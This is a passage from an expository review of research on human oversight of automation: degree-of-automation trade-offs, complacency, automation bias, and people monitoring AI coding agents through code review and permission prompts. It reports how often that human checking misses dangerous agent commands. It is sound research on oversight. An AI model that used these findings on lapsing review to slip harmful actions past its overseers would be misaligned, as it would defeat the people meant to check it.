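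The method can show the direction of an effect but not its size. Delays of half a second and ten seconds get the same rank if both are significant. An experiment with only two systems can score only −1, 0 or 1, so it may count for more than a larger experiment with a mixed result. A real effect that a small experiment failed to detect counts as zero, so the averages may be too low. Endsley's meta-analysis of awareness had the opposite problem because it left such results out.

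The figure for awareness needs particular caution. It includes direct tests such as SAGAT, but it also counts errors, like following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness. Flach criticised the same circularity in accident reports.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which automation starts to do more harm. Six of the experiments compared systems that analyse information with systems that also choose an action. Among these, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The result fits the idea that people who choose an action themselves have to work out what the facts mean. It led to the advice that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch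 and Manzey had worked on both. The team also found the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action by searching the data for patterns, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in these experiments were students. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, points out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel working outside their specialty, and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a failure, and it found no effect. The military experiment had six participants, and another had three in each condition. The meta-analysis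 therefore contains almost no evidence for either side about how experts handle failures.

The two researchers already had data on experts from their own experiment, though Wickens and colleagues note that they had not originally planned it as a test of the lumberjack effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes how licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews worked at four degrees of automation, from fully manual upward, with a computerised procedure system doing more of the work at each higher degree. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve failed to close during a routine test, so the automation could not go on to its next step and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and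 an automatic reactor shutdown.

More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. Their awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

The finding on awareness is the least secure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues rightly object that knowing that a valve's state matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. An operator could rate a fuel pump as very important and still not know that it has stopped. Endsley added in 2024 that operators may have worked out what mattered only by the end of the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that process control has no established test of awareness, and that operators were rating a recurring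 problem, not recalling one brief event. Their reply makes the ratings more believable as a measure of understanding, but the ratings still don't measure what operators knew when the valve stuck.

The null result for performance is harder to dismiss. Wickens and colleagues were right to ask about statistical power, because with only eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added comparable data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the power to 94 percent. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they held to their sceptical conclusion. Any power figure assumes an effect of a particular size, so they could have missed a small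 delay, but probably not a large one.

Endsley also objected that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews would have expected trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution. The task had therefore not become easy, but the crews may still have expected a fault, and the lumberjack effect is mainly about failures that people do not expect.

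Two of the other objections are weaker. The first is that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. But the dispute is about whether more automation makes failures harder to handle, which researchers can test separately. The second is that operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more attention. The ratings are a good reason to investigate further, but operators may feel less involved, or dislike an unfamiliar system, and still handle a fault equally well.

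Endsley's broader defence was that the effect makes trouble more likely but not certain, so one experiment that doesn't find it proves little. Endsley also argued that real accidents show experts are vulnerable too, and classed 58 percent, or about 15, of a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation as cases in which the crew was out of the loop or had lost awareness. The list shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it can't show that the problem grows with the degree of automation, because it leaves out flights on which crews recovered and includes no comparison with less automated aircraft.

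### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the fault was in the valve rather than the automation. They argued that in a proper test, the procedure system itself would stop working or give wrong advice. If it keeps working, a more automated system might even help the crew manage the fault. Endsley accepted their other four objections but disagreed with this one, and considered the stuck valve typical of many real failures.

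In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that defining failure very narrowly or very broadly weakens predictions about what people will do. A definition that covers only faults in the automation itself excludes accidents in which the software worked as designed but received bad data. If the definition covers anything the operator did not expect, two researchers may be studying quite different events under the same name. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification in between, with three main types.

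| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses power or has a programming error |
| Systemic | A faulty sensor sends wrong data to automation that is otherwise working |
| Breakdown between person and machine | The automation enters a mode that the operator cannot see |

Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* widens the discussion by placing failures within a system of several people and several machines. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) also widens it by emphasizing what the display shows a flight crew, since accidents can also happen when the automation "performs as designed".

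The lumberjack effect depends less on which component broke than on what the operator has to do about it. If the automation visibly stops, the crew only has to take over. Lost awareness should hurt them more when the automation keeps running on bad data, because they first have to notice that something is wrong. The stuck valve halted the procedure, so it was a reasonable test of how crews handle a visible stop but a poor test of how they handle bad data.

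*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that students using more automated air traffic control software were slower to resolve the conflicts between aircraft that it missed. In the experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflict itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed 6 of the 30 conflicts without warning.

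The two versions fall on either side of the line between analysis and action. The experiment had 102 people in each group and was far larger than the nuclear study, but the students had only about an hour's training, and the software missed one conflict in five. It is still unknown whether licensed controllers would show the same delay with a system that hardly ever fails.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator

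The trade-off assumes that the degree of automation stays fixed. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine during the work. For example, it can give more help when the operator is overloaded and less when the workload drops, which in principle would keep the operator involved the rest of the time. The trigger can be an event in the task, the operator's performance, a bodily signal or a model's prediction that the operator will struggle.

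Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used performance as the trigger. In their simulation, one person identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map. Occasionally an icon on the map moved, and the person had to press a key when they noticed.

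A first experiment, with 16 people and no automation, tested whether this was a sensitive measure of awareness. People noticed 35 percent of the moves while identifying targets, but only 13 percent when the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing at the same time.

In the main experiment, another 16 people each did 12 five-minute missions. In some, they had no help. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, regardless of performance. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the missions.

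| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid improved awareness, which is further evidence that automation can help people who have too much to do. The adaptive aid seems to have helped more. With it, people noticed about 35 percent more moves than with the fixed aid (the figure of 54 percent given in one place in the paper is a miscalculation). They also did better on the questions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

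However, something other than adaptation, possibly chance, must have produced most of this advantage. The 16 people did 64 adaptive missions, and in 60 of them they performed poorly enough to trigger the software, which gave them the same help at the same moment as the fixed aid did. Even if detection had risen from 0 to 100 percent in the other four missions, the average would have gone up by only about 6 percentage points, and the actual difference was 15.

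The software also never failed in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues. They showed that help at a busy time can improve awareness, but they did not show that people who get this help can cope when it stops.

An adaptive system also needs a trigger that predicts trouble. Griffiths and colleagues looked for one by asking their students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the software. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was. The team's previous study had found no effect of workload, and had linked rising trust to slower responses. Because the results differed between the two studies, a designer could not safely use workload or trust as a trigger.

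The 2026 review *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a measurement identifies a person's mental state, that it forecasts harm, and that it justifies changing the automation. Each needs its own evidence. Even with a perfect measure of fatigue, a designer would face a dilemma. A tired controller may need more help with routine traffic but is also less likely to catch what the software misses, and automating more of the task could make the controller even less likely to catch it.

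To test whether adaptation avoids the trade-off, experimenters would have to make the aid fail soon after it switches on. They would also need a comparison group whose aid switches on at the same times as the adaptive group's, regardless of how the comparison group is doing. Both groups would then get the same amount of help, so any difference in how they handled the failure would come from whether the aid's timing responded to how they were doing.

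## Complacency in monitoring a machine

In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students had to keep checking the traffic themselves to catch conflicts the software missed. Complacency means checking an automated system less than the likelihood and consequences of its failure warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define it more briefly as "sub-optimal monitoring". Under both definitions, complacency depends on how much someone checks relative to how much they should, so a missed failure alone does not establish it.

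In ordinary speech, "complacency" suggests a fault of character. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, lists ignored warnings, overconfidence and neglected procedures among the things accident reports call complacency, often with a hint of wilful neglect. But an operator who hardly looks at an automated gauge may be working hard on something else. Complacency should depend on how the machine has behaved, which distinguishes it from fatigue and the vigilance decrement. A tired person also does worse at tasks that involve no automation, and the vigilance decrement affected radar observers whose equipment did none of the detecting for them.

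### The flight simulation of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

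For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

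Fatigue and the vigilance decrement don't easily explain these results. The decrement takes about twenty minutes to develop, but people whose machine varied in reliability had been watching for just as long. Monitoring with no other task is also more monotonous, so it should have produced at least as large a decrement. Detection was poor when people had other work to do and the machine behaved consistently.

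### Attention and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat attention as central to complacency. In their account, manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and people shift their attention to the tasks that will not get done without them. They argue that automation bias, using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, depends on similar processes.

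A model of eye movements makes the idea more precise. In Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, the chance that someone looks at a display depends on four things:

looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes to it. Expectancy is how likely something is to happen there, and value is the importance of the task the display serves. If a machine has worked perfectly all day, the operator expects nothing to go wrong and looks at its display less, even though the task matters as much as before.

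Wickens and colleagues tested the model with a simulated robotic arm. Participants practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then did seven trials. On the seventh, the automation had the wrong coordinates and guided the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards failed too. People whose autopilot moved the arm handled the failure worse than people who steered it themselves along a displayed line. The model accurately predicted how much worse, which supports the idea that the autopilot group had looked less at what the arm was doing.

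More automation does not always make people check less. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* compared three aids that automated different amounts of the work and found complacency regardless of the degree of automation.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The attention account would predict this, since practice with a machine that keeps working only strengthens the expectation that it will not fail. The effect may still differ in size between the two groups, because finding it in both does not show how large it is in each.

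### Missing a failure is not enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. An operator with several things to monitor cannot look at them all at once, so even the best possible schedule for checking them will miss some failures.

Suppose a warning light comes on for 10 seconds at an unpredictable moment, and the operator's other work makes it best to check the light once every 40 seconds. An operator who follows this schedule perfectly will still miss the light three times out of four, while one who checks only once every two minutes may happen to see it. If investigators judged the two by that one event, they would blame the wrong operator. To show complacency, they need to know how often each operator looked and how often it would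 have been best to look.

The 1993 experiment measured how many failures people detected, so it does not answer the objection. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed it by calculating the best pattern of looking in a similar flight simulation and comparing that pattern with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so, and they may have been slow to learn when to look.

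The model also implied that the best pattern was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. This seems odd, since a more reliable machine should need less checking. One possible reason is that experimenters have to fit many failures into a short session, so even the more reliable machine may fail often enough to be worth checking.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how the value of checking depends on reliability. Let *p* be the probability that the machine has failed in a given case, *L* the loss that a check would avoid if it had, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

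*pL* > *c*

Suppose a check costs 1 and prevents a loss of 500 whenever there is a failure. The table compares two ways of handling 10,000 cases.

| Probability of failure | Failures in 10,000 cases | Cost of checking every case | Loss if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

An operator who does not check the first machine is complacent. Not checking the second machine is cheaper, even though the operator will miss every failure. The break-even failure rate is *p* = *c*/*L* = 0.002, or one failure in 500 cases. If the loss per failure were 5,000, however, checking the second machine would be worthwhile.

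Checking a machine takes time that the operator could spend on other tasks. This may explain why people in the 1993 experiment monitored so well when they had no other task. It does not explain why people monitored less well when the automation's reliability was constant, because for some of them that reliability was always low, which gave them the strongest reason to check.

The rule suits machines that produce separate results, such as diagnoses, each of which the operator can check or accept. Other faults persist until someone finds them, and for these the question is how often to look. Let *r* be the number of failures per hour, *h* the loss for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed and *T* the time between checks. A fault will last *T*/2 on average before the next check, so the total cost per hour is about

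*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rh*). If a check costs 1, a fault costs 50 an hour and the machine fails once in 100 hours, the operator should check every 2 hours. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the operator should check every 20 hours. The machine has become 100 times as reliable, but the best interval is only 10 times as long.

A more reliable machine justifies less checking. Designers who want people to keep checking a very reliable machine can make each check easier, for instance with a display that shows the relevant facts at a glance. Otherwise they are asking operators to do checks that will nearly always seem, and often are, a waste of time.

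Operators also have to estimate how often the machine fails, and experience is a poor guide when failures are rare. If a machine fails in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. More than a third of its operators would therefore see no failures in 100 cases, although with the costs in the table they should still be checking every case. An operator would need to see about 1,500 cases without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below the break-even point of 0.002.

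Someone may check a machine too little because they underestimate the risk, or because they see it correctly and accept it. Aerossurance describes Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to replace the word "complacency" with these two ideas, risk perception and risk tolerance. The distinction is useful because evidence about failure rates might help someone who underestimates the risk but would not change the mind of someone who already accepts it.

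### Training people with failures

If a perfect record misleads people, letting them see the machine fail during training might correct the impression. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and gave a diagnosis. To check the system, the students had to click on a gauge, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks.

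The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
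| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little good, since four out of five students who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the machine missed. Experiencing one failure during the real task then had about the same effect as the training, because the two groups did almost equally well the second time the machine missed a fault.

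The training did not make students more careful about everything. Before accepting a diagnosis, both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings needed to verify it, and they were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training but missed no faults. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable, so training would have to include failures of each important function.

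Students who noticed the first fault the machine missed had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. With only 23 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference, but the result is a reason not to infer how much someone checks from whether they caught a failure.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students to see how long the effect lasts. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who met a false diagnosis at the start opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings on later faults, and those who did not opened 92.0 percent, a difference that lasted the whole session. Checking did not decline significantly in either group as correct diagnoses accumulated, which counts against the idea that every success makes people a little more complacent. Both groups checked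 far more than the students in the earlier study, so there was less room for improvement.

People can also open a reading without taking it in, so a count of clicks can overstate how well they checked. Four students opened every reading they needed in order to reject a wrong diagnosis, but they accepted the diagnosis anyway and could not properly report afterwards what they had seen.

These studies measured how complete each check was, but not whether a complete check was worth the time. In training, the aid missed one fault in five, which would justify a lot of checking. If the real machine fails once in 10,000 cases, people who have learned to expect failures at the training rate may check too much and leave too little time for their other work. Trainers who use this method should therefore also tell people how often the real machine fails.

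### People who check AI agents

Many people monitor coding agents at work, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. One way to monitor them is code review, in which a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent.

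The study found evidence against some innocent explanations. The increase followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better AI models probably don't explain all of it. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The typical code change did not get smaller, though size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to complete, which the study attributes to changes waiting in a queue as reviewers' workloads grew.

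This is good evidence that reviewers checked less, but not that they checked too little. They may have learned which kinds of change an agent handles well. To call the decline complacency, researchers would need to know how many faults got through and how much effort the extra reviewing would have taken.

People can also check an agent by approving its actions one at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40 percent. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It also notes, in a study reprinted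 in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default setting required approval for every action, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to suit them.

A count of approvals would not show this change of strategy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four ways to oversee an agent: setting limits in advance, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who approves every action may still be checking the agent's work in one of these ways. But watching helps only if the user can stop a harmful action in time, and a command that deletes files may finish before anyone reacts.

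Users who get permission prompts approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is weak evidence of inattention, because someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. A test with commands known to be dangerous provides better evidence. Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

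Whether the rule above would call this complacency depends on how common dangerous commands are. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 5 seconds and that a dangerous command would destroy eight hours (28,800 seconds) of work. If reading always revealed the danger, it would be worthwhile as long as more than one command in 5,760 was dangerous. If reading revealed the danger only 17 percent of the time, as it did early in the test sessions, more than about one in 980 would have to be dangerous. The published figures do not include the real rate. If it is well below one in 5,760, users are right to click through the prompts, at least when they can lose no more than a day's work.

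The decline within a session also has more than one possible explanation. Users may have learned that most prompts were harmless and so read fewer of them, or they may have been tired or bored by the repetition. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but the figures do not separate fatigue from complacency. Experimenters could separate them by giving some users a break and others accurate information about the rate of dangerous commands. The break should help if the cause is fatigue, and the information should help if users have underestimated the risk.

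In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several plans, using a program called a classifier to screen commands. In the same test, the classifier stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it also found that users got more work done with automatic approval, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 percent is very large.

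The classifier also changes how much users should check. If one command in 500 was dangerous before, the classifier reduces that to about one in 4,500. If users still catch 17 percent of the dangerous commands that remain, reading each prompt would have been worthwhile before the classifier was added but would not be afterwards.

Users who stop checking altogether cannot tell if the classifier gets worse. The simple rule leaves this out because it counts only the loss that a check prevents in the case at hand. A check also gives information about how often the machine fails, so an occasional one can be worthwhile even when *pL* is less than *c*. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, include such checks in a proposed system for defending a submarine's computers. AI would handle more of the security alerts when the crew was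 busy, but it would record every alert it handled alone and regularly send some cases to a person for review. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether this keeps operators attentive. A random sample might contain almost no failures, and reviewers could come to approve the sampled cases as automatically as the rest, so the test should include some known errors.

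## Automation bias in decisions

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer who approves the output may not have checked it, or may have checked it and still deferred to the machine. This bias can lead to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. A commission error is following wrong machine advice despite available evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a message reports a fire, even though the engine's gauges read normal.

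Complacency, by contrast, concerns how much someone checks. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings may show both complacency and automation bias, but one who opens every reading and still follows a wrong diagnosis is not complacent. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias more broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would cover both cases. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that words like "over-reliance" suggest a single cause for errors that have several, and so encourage remedies, such as more training, that address only some of the causes. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark might have overlooked it without any software, because it was hard to see. To attribute an omission to the machine, researchers need to know how often people miss the same thing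 without it.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Suppose a radiologist uses a system that is right in 95 percent of cases. The system misses a cancer that is visible on a scan, and the radiologist accepts the result. As with complacency, one bad outcome does not prove automation bias.

Let the machine be right with probability *a* and the radiologist, working alone, with probability *r*. If the question is yes or no and their errors are independent, then whenever they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

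*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.80, this is 0.19/0.23, or about 83 percent. A radiologist who always deferred to the system would be right in most disagreements, but any given case could be among the 17 percent in which the system is wrong.

However, *r* should describe the case at hand. If the scan shows a sign that radiologists read correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance that the machine is right falls to 16 percent, and deferring to it means ignoring the better evidence. A radiologist who has barely looked at the scan cannot know whether it shows such a sign. The formula also treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up as equally bad. A missed cancer usually does more harm, so a radiologist who suspects cancer may be right to overrule a machine that is probably correct.

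Deferring to a machine is reasonable when someone has looked at the evidence and has reason to think the machine is more reliable on that kind of case. It is automation bias when they accept the machine's answer instead of examining or weighing the evidence themselves. Both can lead to the same decision, so researchers have to study how people reach it.

### The flight experiment of 1999

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Each of the 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that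 the gauges and map were always right.

Eight flights of about eight minutes each contained 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's report to NASA gives the averages.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
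| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students caught nearly all the events that the aided students often missed, so the events were not hard to see. The aided students also did not think the machine was perfect. They estimated on average that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Aided students who felt the machine had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

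Even so, the aid improved the total score. With it, people gave about 0.13 more correct responses per ordinary event and about 0.52 fewer per event on which it failed. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would raise the total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. But that calculation weights every event equally, and in a real aircraft one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many prompt button presses.

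Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had heard beforehand about five other indicators of a fire, and said afterwards that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there, so pilots' own accounts are weak evidence of what they checked.

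### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation for automation bias is that people stop looking for evidence once the machine has given an answer, to save effort. Another is that they treat the computer as an authority and give less weight to anything that contradicts it. People should mostly be unaware of the contrary evidence if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they should know about it and follow the machine anyway.

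Skitka's team tested whether people defer to computers. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for both sources. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, though some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Students generally chose the more reliable source, which is evidence against a general tendency to defer to computers. But they had no other tasks, and real operators seldom know exactly how reliable their instruments are.

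In a version set in a nuclear plant, people preferred acting to doing nothing, whichever source called for action. When the computer called for an emergency shutdown and the gauges showed no problem, they favoured the computer by an average of 0.36. When the sources swapped roles, they favoured the gauges by an average of 0.38. In the flight experiment the aid's wrong instructions always called for an action, so some of the commission errors may reflect this preference and have little to do with automation.

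Researchers can also record which evidence people open. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 42 engineering students used a diagnostic aid in the life-support simulation from the complacency studies. Eighteen of them followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted it, while those who accepted it read at their usual speed.

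Reichenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of 88 students. Eleven followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them without taking them in, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Most of these errors therefore arose before the students weighed the evidence. However, the readings in this simulation clearly contradicted the aid. A medical image is often ambiguous, which leaves more room for a machine's output to change how a doctor interprets it.

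### Doctors with faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
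|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not transfer directly to hospitals. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping.

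In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With the tool, readers found a median of 39 percent of the cancers it had missed, down from 71 percent when reading alone. They also made slightly fewer fixations on those images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. But they correctly cleared 39 percent of the cases where the tool had raised a false alarm, up from 21 percent alone. The AI reading always came second, so these changes may partly reflect readers becoming more reluctant to report anything, which would lower both detection and false alarms.

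Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, while those with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with partly faulty advice do worse than doctors with none.

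Other studies found that doctors seldom adopted a machine's mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. Experts under time pressure did not give up correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

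These rates look very different partly because they depend on how often the machine is wrong. If it errs in a fraction *e* of cases and people adopt a fraction *f* of its errors, the harm affects a fraction *ef* of all cases. For the lung study this is 0.023 × 0.10, or about 0.2 percent. An experimenter who makes half of the advice wrong can measure *f* with few participants, but will greatly overstate the harm from a machine that is rarely wrong.

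### National security decisions

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether knowledge of AI affects automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a security context, with help from a human or an AI described as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short course might therefore make some beginners more likely to accept wrong advice, although the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

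*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from the US Military Academy, because the public does not make military decisions. The military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. Training may explain the difference, but the academy also selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived.

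### Answering first and slowing down

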